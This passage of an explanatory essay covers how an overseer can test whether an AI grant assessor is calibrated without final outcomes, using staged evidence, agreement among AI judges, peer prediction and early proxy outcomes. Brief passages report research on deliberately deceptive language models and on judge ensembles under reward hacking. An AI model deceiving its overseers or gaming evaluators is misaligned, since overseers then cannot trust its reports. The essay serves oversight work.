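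The models are also now old. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, showed less entrenchment than the others, so the results may not hold for current reasoning models.

A model's beliefs can drift even when it does no explicit reasoning. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing their earlier answers. On a common-sense question, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, although it received no new facts. Showing it five independently sampled answers at the start greatly reduced the drift.

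### Noise that looks like retreat

Random error can make an assessor seem to retreat from confident judgments when its underlying beliefs haven't changed. In the earlier example, the funder ran the new version twice, and 300 of the 1,000 proposals switched between 10% and 90%. Of the 500 at 90% in the first run, 350 stayed there and 150 dropped to 10%, so the group's average in the second run was 66%. If the funder had waited a year between the runs, it might have attributed the 24-point fall to new evidence.

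If each measured belief is the true belief plus independent noise with variance σ², a rational assessor's Martingale Score will be about

−σ² / (Var(true belief) + σ²)

instead of zero. The noise variance in the example is 0.096 and the stable variance is 0.064, so the score is −0.6. Noise also adds 2σ² to the movement at each step, which here is 0.192.

Whether to remove this effect depends on where the noise comes from. If the funder acts on single runs, the random differences are part of the judgments it uses, and those judgments really are overconfident. Augenblick and Rabin make a similar point about people whose beliefs fluctuate at random. But if a second model adds the noise when it reads beliefs from a reasoning trace, the noise isn't the assessor's error. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the 20% excess among human forecasters. It would have to be so large that 95% of the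 reports from someone whose true belief was 50% would span nearly 50 points.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, correct the slope with a third measurement. If b₁, b₂ and b₃ are successive measurements of a belief, the corrected score is

Cov(b₃ − b₂, b₁) / Cov(b₂, b₁).

The usual method compares the change b₃ − b₂ with b₂, so the same error in b₂ appears on both sides. The corrected method compares the change with b₁ instead, whose error is unrelated to the errors in b₂ and b₃. In a simulation of a perfectly rational agent with noisy measurements, the usual score was −0.035, which would wrongly suggest overreaction, and the corrected score was 0.002. The correction assumes that errors at different steps are independent, so it can't remove a bias that persists from step to step.

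The funder can do something similar with two runs at the start, grouping the proposals by the first run and measuring later changes from the second. In the example, the top group averages 66% both in the second run and a year later, so the false retreat disappears.

Akke and colleagues used the correction to study five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the models searched for the best protein, catalyst or set of reaction conditions. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a batch of 3 to 10 experiments and then received the results. GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimated the model's confidence that each option, such as a particular solvent, was part of the best combination.

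All five models changed their beliefs too much in response to the data, and their corrected scores were negative, whether the prompts gave the real chemical names, generic labels or no chemistry at all. The first update was about three times as large as later ones. Beliefs inferred from the experiments the models chose showed the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend only on how GPT-5-mini read the models' reasoning.

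This is the opposite of what He and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible. Independent measurement noise lowers the score, so it can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores. The bigger difference is that He and colleagues' models mostly reasoned about information they already had, while Akke and colleagues' models kept receiving new results. An assessor could reach an extreme view through reasoning and then abandon it too readily when data arrived, though neither study tested both stages on the same task.

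### Releasing evidence in stages

An overseer can get revisions without waiting years by giving the AI evidence in stages. The funder can show it only the summary of each proposal, then add the full text, the expert reviews and any pilot results in turn, recording its judgment at each stage. Suppose the new version rates a group of proposals at 90% after reading the summaries, but at 75% on average after reading the full texts. If individual revisions have a standard deviation of 30 points, 25 such proposals give about an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

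The overseer should fix the order of the documents in advance and tell the assessor what kinds of document will follow. If the staff always held back a proposal's worst weakness until last, judgments would fall on average even if the assessor had used the earlier documents perfectly. Fresh sessions prevent the assessor from sticking to its previous answer, but they may add noise, which repeated runs can measure. Some proposals should go through the same number of rounds with no new documents, because any drift in those judgments can't be a response to new evidence.

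It also helps to include both weak and strong evidence, partly because strong evidence exposes simple stretching. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If an AI did the same, the two errors could cancel in an average over all stages, so the overseer should calculate a separate slope for each stage.

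Staged release tests every judgment except the last, which is the one the funder will use. An assessor could revise its judgment sensibly as it went from the summary to the full proposal to the reviews, and still be overconfident once it had read everything. Testing that final judgment requires information that wasn't in the file, such as an early measurement of the project's progress.

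## Can agreement among assessors stand in for outcomes?

Other assessors could supply some of the missing evidence. Once the new version has read a proposal's whole file, the funder can give the same file to other companies' AIs, or to people, and see whether they reach the same judgment. Assessors with real information should agree more often than they would by chance. But assessors can also agree because they make the same mistakes, which makes them look far more accurate than they are.

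### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Suppose a second company's AI also gives 10% to 500 proposals and 90% to the other 500. Count a rating as correct if it falls on the right side of 50%, so that calibrated ratings of 10% and 90% are correct 90% of the time. If each AI is correct with probability c and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

a = c² + (1 − c)².

Two AIs that are correct 90% of the time would agree on about 820 of the 1,000 proposals, and two that are correct 60% of the time would agree on about 520. The funder can also work backwards. If the two AIs are equally accurate and better than chance,

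c = ½ + ½√(2a − 1),

so counting agreements would show whether the ratings deserve to be so extreme, with no outcomes at all.

The catch is that the errors have to be independent given the truth. Once we know that a project failed, learning that one AI rated it at 90% must not change the chance that the other did too. Two AIs that both overrate proposals from famous universities break this condition. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the effect with a standard formula. If the error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the errors have correlation r, both AIs are wrong with probability

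e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

Suppose each AI is wrong 40% of the time and r is 0.39, the average Kohli (2026) found among nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Both are then wrong on 25% of the proposals, instead of the 16% expected if their errors were independent, and they agree on 71%. A funder who assumed independence would conclude from that agreement that each AI was correct 82% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

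### Reciprocal scoring

Rewarding agreement can also motivate forecasters when nobody can check their answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting people with strong track records, splitting them into two separate groups, and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

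Lazier strategies can be stable too. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. Answering zero takes no effort, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. Each of these is an equilibrium, because anyone who switches to a different answer loses the prize. But if Anna always does the serious modelling, and the others know that somebody will, only 500 million can win, so Bob and Charlie have to do the work as well. This assumes that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone who works hard expects the others to reach the same answer.

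Agreement among forecasters doesn't make their answer correct. In the formal model of Karger and colleagues, each forecaster receives an unbiased signal of the truth, with its own independent error, and scores worse for being far from the truth or from the others' average. The forecaster's own signal is the best available guess at both, so honest reporting is optimal. This is still true if every signal contains the same hidden error, so everyone reports honestly and the group converges on the wrong number.

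The first of two studies tested whether the method reduces accuracy. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three ways to win $100: by being among the five most accurate, by being among the five closest to a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters also took part.

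| Group | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 |
| Accuracy prize | 423 | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

The errors are in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, and lower is better. The accuracy prize and reciprocal scoring gave about the same result (p = 0.40), and both beat the lottery. On a second measure covering the participants' whole range of estimates, the accuracy prize did slightly better (p = 0.03). Reciprocal scoring therefore motivates people about as well as the accuracy prize does. But the panel was more accurate than the participants, so moving towards it usually meant moving towards the truth. That may not hold for the funder, whose new version may be better than its panel.

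In the second study, conducted in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predicted each other's forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths, both without policy changes and under 13 possible policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020 (rank correlation 0.83). Nobody can observe what the untried policies would have done, but later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It often found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had considered the best single policy.

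The forecasts that assumed no policy changes were easier to check. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was almost 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September. So two teams can agree closely about which policies are best even when their forecasts of total deaths are far too low.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using private information, which is what a sharper assessor would have. Suppose the new version notices something that justifies 90%, but expects the other group's median to be 60%. With a squared penalty, it expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 90% and none for reporting 60%. Karger and colleagues give the example of an article in a language that few people read. Their remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10%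 chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But fifty copies of the same AI would tend to miss the same things, and the new version's advantage may be better reasoning about a file that everyone has read.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who invented the method, are also cautious about it. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, they call such measures a "silver standard" and would trust them only where the measures demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help predict facts that someone can check.

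### Scoring forecasts against a crowd estimate

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, put a proxy, such as the crowd's combined forecast, in place of the outcome in the Brier score. Let θ be an event's true chance, f a forecast and P the proxy. If the proxy averages θ over events whose true chance is θ, the expected penalty is

E[(f − P)² | θ] = (f − θ)² + Var(P | θ).

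The last term is the same for every forecaster, so the ranking is right on average, even if the proxy is wrong on every individual question. The outcome itself meets the condition, because an event with a 70% chance gives a 1 in 70% of cases and a 0 in the rest, which averages 0.7. But if the proxy averages θ + b instead, the ranking favours forecasters whose judgments are close to θ + b.

Witkowski and colleagues tested this on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Their proxy was the mean forecast, extremised with a = 2. They tried to identify the better forecaster in each of 210 pairs who had answered many of the same questions. Scoring a pair on two separate sets of 30 outcomes gave the same winner 71% of the time. By the formula for c above, this implies that scoring on either set identified the truly better forecaster about 82% of the time.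 Scoring against the proxy on 30 questions, which requires no outcomes, did so about 73% of the time. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than outcomes, probably because scores based on so few outcomes are very noisy.

This is impressive, but a crowd of hundreds is usually more accurate than its individual members. The funder's proxy may be less accurate than the assessor it wants to test, and such a proxy is unsuitable even if it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the new version is a real improvement, so that proposals in its upper group do have a 90% chance of success. As in the re-sorting test, the old version rated 62.5% of that group at 60% and the rest at 40%. Its average for the group is 52.5%, which is 37.5 points too low, because it lacks the information that distinguishes these proposals from the others.

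### Peer prediction for language models

A better-informed assessor may still be able to help predict what less-informed ones will say, much as a good teacher can predict students' mistakes. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use this idea to score language models. One model, the source, answers a question, and so does another, the target. A third model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is before and after seeing the source's answer. The source's score is

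ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

The source's answer only has to help the expert predict the target's answer, so the two don't have to match. If all the models share prior beliefs, honest and informative answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward. If their priors differ, a similar result holds approximately, provided there are enough varied models.

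Peer prediction can work with a very weak expert. Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters. In another experiment, LLM judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

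These experiments tested deliberate deception, not honest mistakes that all the models share. Suppose the funder's AI and a peer agree on 82% of proposals. Seeing the AI's "yes" raises the expert's probability that the peer will say "yes" from 50% to 82%, and the average score is about 0.22. The score would be the same whether the two AIs were each right 90% of the time with independent errors or 60% of the time with an error correlation of about 0.63.

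Peer prediction can also miss an assessor that consistently exaggerates its confidence. If the assessor always writes 90% where it used to write 60%, an expert that knows this learns just as much from the new number as from the old one.

### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. To measure how much a panel of k judges is really worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

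effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With r = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
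| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better AI answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On the first task, a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been about 94% accurate. The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the first three tasks, so people also share errors, but less than the judges do. This comparison is rough because the same people's majority view defined the correct answers.

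The pattern also appears in multiple-choice tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of 15 models, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more correlated errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

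Using models from different developers offers limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues used the internal states of 15 open models to predict whether each model considered a claim true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal states, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

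Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the answers. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two models that both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. These claims contradict each other, so the models share an error whichever one is true. If both models accepted only the false claim, their agreement would look the same as agreement on the truth.

One model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to hard science questions. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1, by now an old model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

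Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when they have no common source of error. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 resolved questions, found an average error correlation of 0.77, and concluded that the three models are effectively a single source. But an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so facing the same outcome is enough to make the models' errors correlate. Two calibrated judges who always say 30% or 70%, and whose evidence is independent given the outcome, would have an error correlation of 0.84. A better sign of shared error is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

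### Why a panel looks too certain

Suppose nine judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and the correct answer is "yes" half the time. In 40% of cases, a shared influence makes them all give the same answer, which is still right 70% of the time. In the other 60%, they judge independently. This gives an error correlation of 0.4, close to the figure Kohli found. The table shows how likely a unanimous panel is to be right.

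| Judges | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 77% |
| 3 | 93% | 78% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 76% |
| 9 | 99.95% | 72% |

If nine judges all agreed, a funder who assumed they were independent would be almost certain of their verdict, but it would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Unanimity becomes weaker evidence as a panel grows beyond three judges, because independent judges so rarely all agree that a shared influence is the more likely explanation. Real panels are less extreme, since influences rarely affect every judge equally. When Kohli's panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time.

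Numerical scores have the same problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that averaging J judges, whose errors each have variance σ² and average correlation r, leaves an error variance of

σ²(1/J + (J − 1)r/J).

Suppose nine judges score a proposal out of 100, each with a typical error of 10 points, and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.39. Judging by their disagreement alone, we would estimate the typical error of their average at about 2.6 points, but it is 6.8. The error they share moves all the scores together, so it doesn't add to the disagreement.

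### When one assessor disagrees with the rest

Suppose nine AIs give a proposal a 60% chance and the new version gives it 90%. The nine may have overlooked something, or the new version may be wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the judges can't be detected from the judges' scores alone. If each score is the true quality plus an error, adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every error leaves the scores unchanged. The proposal could deserve the 60% that all nine gave it, or it could deserve 90% and all nine could be 30 points too low.

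The funder could show the new version's reasons to the other assessors. If the new version has found a flaw in a calculation that they can check, they may come to agree with it, and its information is then no longer private. But persuasive reasons can be wrong, and a better overall judgment may not depend on a single fact that others can verify. The funder could also wait for other developers to build equally capable models. Agreement from those models would be encouraging, though less so if they had been trained on the same data.

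Until then, a consensus measure can perform worst when the funder most needs it. The table shows how five possible new versions score against the calibrated old version, under the squared penalty of Witkowski and colleagues, and against outcomes.

| New version | Penalty against the old version | Brier score against outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the old version | 0 | 0.24 |
| Always 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 |
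| Stretching | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Real gain | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Random re-sorting | 0.15 | 0.39 |

The measure penalizes the real gain and the random re-sorting equally, even though they are the best and worst assessors in the table. A funder that used this measure to choose its AI would reject both in favor of a copy of the assessor it already had.

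## How can early or noisy outcomes be used as proxies?

Early results from the projects can show that a lone assessor was right, which other assessors' opinions can't. Suppose the funder backs all 1,000 projects. After two years, it can find out which pilot studies worked, which teams have published and which have won more funding, although it won't yet know which projects will succeed. Each of these results is a *proxy outcome*, an early, noisy or indirect measurement used in place of the outcome itself. Even a very noisy proxy can reveal overconfidence, as long as its errors don't favour the same projects as the assessor does.

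### Harmless noise

Suppose an inspector who hasn't seen the AI's ratings scores every project's progress after two years. The funder knows from past projects how such scores relate to success, and rescales them so that eventual successes average 1 and eventual failures average 0. Within each group, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. They are a poor guide to individual projects, because about one in six eventual failures scores above 0.5.

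Let f be the judgment, Y the outcome and Z the proxy, so that the proxy's error is U = Z − Y. Regressing the proxy on the judgment gives the slope

Cov(f, Z)/Var(f) = Cov(f, Y)/Var(f) + Cov(f, U)/Var(f).

The first term on the right is the true calibration slope. The second is zero if the proxy's error is unrelated to the judgment, in which case the proxy gives the right slope on average, however noisy it is.

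Because progress scores are noisy, the funder needs more projects. With the same error risks as in the earlier calculation, detecting a version whose 90% judgments come true 60% of the time takes about 10 known outcomes or 27 progress scores. If they come true 75% of the time, it takes about 33 outcomes or 100 scores. The funder has 1,000 projects, which is enough to make up for the noise. The same formula applies to the later forecasts and crowd estimates discussed earlier, which are also proxies.

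### Errors that favour the same projects

Now suppose the new version has only stretched the old judgments, so its true slope is 0.25. The funder counts a project as a success if other researchers have cited it often, and this proxy happens to favour the projects the AI favours.

| AI's judgment | True success rate | Success rate by citations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 80% |
| 10% | 40% | 20% |

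The proxy's error averages +0.2 in the upper group and −0.2 in the lower one. Its covariance with the judgments is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and dividing by their variance of 0.16 shows that the error raises the measured slope by 0.5, to 0.75. The funder would conclude that 90% judgments come true 80% of the time, when they actually come true 60% of the time. More projects would only make the funder more confident in this wrong conclusion. Measuring by citations also makes the stretched version's Brier score look better than the old version's (0.17 against 0.20), when it is actually worse (0.33 against 0.24).

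Early outcomes can also make a good assessor look overconfident. Suppose the new version is perfectly calibrated and better than the old one, partly because it recognises ambitious projects that take years to show results. If 65% of its upper group and 35% of its lower group look successful after two years, the slope is 0.375, and the funder would wrongly reject the new version.

A biased proxy can still be useful if the funder can put an upper limit on the bias. With judgments of 10% and 90%, the measured slope rises by 0.25 for every 10 points by which the proxy both overrates the 90% group and underrates the 10% group. Suppose the funder is confident that the bias in each group is at most 10 points in either direction. If the measured slope is 0.25, the true slope is between 0 and 0.5, so the assessor is overconfident. If the measured slope is 0.9, the true slope is between 0.65 and 1.15,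 so the assessor may or may not be overconfident.

### Prestige and self-fulfilling ratings

Citations and AI ratings can share an error because both respond to prestige. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), Howell, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, review ten scientific papers many times, changing only the authors' names and universities. Papers attributed to Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus, got lower quality scores than the same papers attributed to Harvard or Stanford. This happened in the physical, biological and social sciences, although the effect on rejections was smaller and less certain. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) also reports that LLM reviewers strongly favour highly ranked institutions, senior authors and authors with more publications. In a few cases, though, the models overcompensated and favoured lower-ranked institutions.

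Larivière and Gingras (2009), in *The impact factor's Matthew effect*, measured the effect of a journal's prestige on citations. They found 4,532 pairs of apparently identical papers, each pair published in two journals with different impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. The copy in the higher-impact journal got 11.9 citations on average, and the other copy got 6.3. The gap was large in medicine, physics and engineering, but absent in mathematics.

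Larivière and Gingras also cite evidence that economics papers from Harvard and Chicago attract extra citations even after controlling for author and journal quality. An assessor that gives too much weight to a famous name would therefore look better than it is when judged by citations. The funder could reduce the problem by removing names from the proposals before the AI reads them, or by comparing only projects from the same university.

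A rating can also help cause the success it predicts. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a funding competition in which applicants just above the cut-off later accumulated more than twice as much funding as those just below it. The winners had more resources for further applications, and some losers stopped competing. If a funder backs only the projects its AI rates highly and then counts later grants as success, the ratings will come partly true because the funder acted on them. To prevent this, the funder could support some projects regardless of their rating and hide the ratings from anyone whose decisions affect the proxy.

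### Correcting for known error rates

Yes-or-no proxies need a correction even when they are impartial. Suppose a two-year review wrongly fails 20% of the projects that will succeed and wrongly passes 20% of those that won't, regardless of the AI's rating. If 90% of a group will succeed, the review passes

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

If 60% of a group will succeed, the review passes 56%. It pulls every group's measured success rate towards 50%, so the measured slope is 0.6 instead of 1 for a calibrated version and 0.15 instead of 0.25 for the stretched version. The review's error is related to the judgment because a success can only be misread as a failure, and the upper group contains more successes.

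Let m be the share that the proxy counts as successes, e₁ the share of true successes it misses, and e₀ the share of true failures it passes. The true success rate is then

q = (m − e₀)/(1 − e₀ − e₁).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for inaccurate medical tests. It turns 74% back into 90% and 56% back into 60%. But dividing by 0.6 magnifies chance variation. To measure a true rate of 90% as precisely as it could with known outcomes, the funder needs about six times as many reviews. If both error rates were 40%, it would need almost 70 times as many.

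The correction can do harm when the error rates differ between the groups. In the citation example, the proxy wrongly counts 100 of the 200 failures in the upper group as successes and misses 100 of the 200 successes in the lower group. Over all 1,000 projects, it misjudges 20% of the failures and 20% of the successes. A funder that measured the error rates on all the projects together would apply the correction for 20%, which would change the citation rates from 80% and 20% to 100% and 0%. The stretched version would then appear underconfident.

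Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in real data. LLM judges marked two other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's value of 1 − e₀ − e₁ (1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a useless one) was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Correcting both models' results with shared error rates led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better. Fiedler got steadier results from a method that starts with a sample of true labels and uses the judge's marks only to refine the estimate. However, that method needs true labels for each model, which the funder doesn't have for new projects.

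### Scoring against noisy outcomes

Noisy outcomes can also reverse a comparison between two assessors. Suppose the true success rates in the new version's groups are 75% and 25%, so that its Brier score of 0.21 beats the old version's 0.24. A review with 20% error rates makes the new version's success rates look like 65% and 35%. Its Brier score against the review is

(0.9 − 0.65)² + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.29,

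while the old version scores about 0.25. The better assessor loses, because wrong labels cost confident judgments the most. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) discusses this problem and corrected scores that Ferro proposed in 2017.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a correction that works with any strictly proper scoring rule. Let S₁ be the penalty that a judgment would get for a true success and S₀ the penalty for a true failure. The corrected penalties are

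- [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀]/(1 − e₀ − e₁) if the proxy shows a success,
- [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁]/(1 − e₀ − e₁) if the proxy shows a failure.

A 90% judgment has a Brier penalty of 0.01 if the project succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. If the proxy is wrong for 20% of successes and 20% of failures, the corrected penalty is −0.257 when the proxy indicates success and 1.077 when it indicates failure. A project that will succeed gets −0.257 with probability 0.8 and 1.077 with probability 0.2, which averages to the correct penalty of 0.01. For a project that will fail, the average is 0.81, which is also correct. The two versions' corrected scores therefore average 0.21 and 0.24, the same as their true Brier scores. Individual corrected scores vary more than true Brier scores, and the variation grows quickly as the proxy gets worse.

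Liu and Chen estimate unknown error rates from how often several noisy reports agree. Suppose 30% of projects will succeed, and three reviewers each reject 20% of the successes and pass 20% of the failures. One reviewer passes 38% of the projects, any two both pass 22%, and all three pass about 16%. Given the base rate, no other pair of error rates fits all three figures. The equations have no unique solution if the base rate is exactly 50%, as it is for the funder, but adding some past projects with known results would shift the base rate. The method also assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent given the true outcome, but AI judges tend to make the same mistakes.

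### Surrogates for long delays

An early result can predict the outcome well and still be a bad substitute for it. In the late 1980s, doctors hoped to prevent sudden deaths after heart attacks by suppressing irregular heartbeats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them, but in a trial that followed patients for ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. Judging an assessor by heart rhythm would have counted a high rating for these drugs as correct, even though more patients died on them.

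*Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), by the statistician Ross Prentice, proposed a strict criterion for when an early measure can replace the true outcome. Once the early measure is known, also knowing which treatment a patient received must not help predict the outcome. The heart drugs failed this test because they affected survival in ways that their effect on irregular heartbeats didn't reflect.

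For the funder, the AI's judgment takes the place of the treatment. Let S be a project's early results. The criterion becomes

P(success | S, f) = P(success | S).

The funder can learn the right-hand side from past projects. It can then average this over the projects that received a given judgment to get their success rate, and use the rates for different judgments to get the calibration slope, without waiting for the outcomes.

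Suppose that 80% of past projects with a working pilot succeeded, compared with 20% of those whose pilot failed. In the new version's upper group, 70% of the pilots work, and in its lower group 30% do. The estimated success rate in the upper group is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%,

and in the lower group it is 38%. The slope is 0.3, so the new version looks very overconfident.

But the new version's judgments may reflect information that the pilots don't reveal, such as which methods that work will prove too expensive to use. Across both groups, 400 of the 500 projects whose pilots worked will succeed, as will 100 of the 500 whose pilots failed. The upper group could contain between 250 and 450 of these 500 successes, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. At 90%, the new version is perfectly calibrated. Prentice's criterion rules this out by assuming that the AI's judgments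 contain no information about success beyond what the pilots show, which is least plausible when the AI is very good.

Using more early measures makes the criterion more plausible. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one prediction of the long-term outcome. They tested the method on a Californian job-training programme for people on welfare. A trial in Riverside randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

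Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside data and tried to predict that figure from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments. They used data on 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early results related to nine-year employment, without using who had received the training there. The table compares their index with the programme's raw effect on employment up to that point, in percentage points.

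| Quarters of data | Raw early effect | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The raw effect was far too high from the second quarter because the programme's benefits faded. The index came close to the true effect with six quarters of data, more than seven years early, but missed most of it with only one.

The later data also allowed Athey and colleagues to test their assumptions. With six quarters of early results, knowing who had received the training added almost nothing to the prediction, as Prentice's criterion requires. The method also assumes that the same early results predict the same long-term employment in both datasets, which was not quite true. Given the same early results, long-term employment was about one point lower in Riverside than elsewhere, a small but statistically clear difference. Without assuming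 Prentice's criterion, the six-quarter data would have been compatible with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points, and without the second assumption, with any effect from −7.6 to 19.4.

The second assumption would worry a funder of ten-year projects, because the funder can learn how early results relate to final outcomes only from projects that began at least ten years ago. If AI tools now help weak teams publish quickly, an early paper is a less reliable sign of eventual success than it was for those projects.

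An early outcome can also mislead when a hidden cause affects both it and the final outcome, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. For example, rich laboratories may publish early and also succeed more often, so early papers predict success partly because they indicate wealth. If the AI favours projects that publish early because their questions are easy, an index that predicts success from early papers will overestimate how often those projects succeed.

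Technology companies routinely use early results as proxies. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. The experts largely agreed that short experiments rarely get the direction of a long-term effect wrong, and that it is often hard to find a better proxy than an early reading of the long-term measure itself. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

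The job-training results are consistent with this, because the raw early effect had the right direction from the first quarter and was wrong only in size. The funder needs the direction to learn whether the AI's upper group does better than its lower group, but it needs the size to learn whether the AI's 90% judgments are right 90% of the time. An effect's size can change a lot over time. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

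Sometimes the early effect is even the opposite of the long-term effect. When Facebook began sending only relevant notifications, people spent less time on the site at first, but more after a year. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment for finding good early measures or checking them.

### AI judges tuned on later results

In software development, useful outcomes arrive much sooner. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) used them to improve AI judges at Meta. Each judge reads a code change written by an AI agent and passes or fails it. The label comes from what happened later, such as whether the change passed its tests and whether the company merged it into its code or abandoned it. Another LLM studies the cases where the verdict and the label differ and edits the judge's prompt, for up to five rounds. Shahidi and colleagues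 call this calibration, but they aim only to make the judge's verdicts match the labels.

With test results as labels, the judge's agreement with the labels on new tasks rose from 0.36 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Merge decisions are noisier, because teams also abandon sound changes that duplicate others or have gone stale. Shahidi and colleagues therefore added a "teacher" model, which receives the same input as the judge plus the outcome, and drops labels it can't explain.

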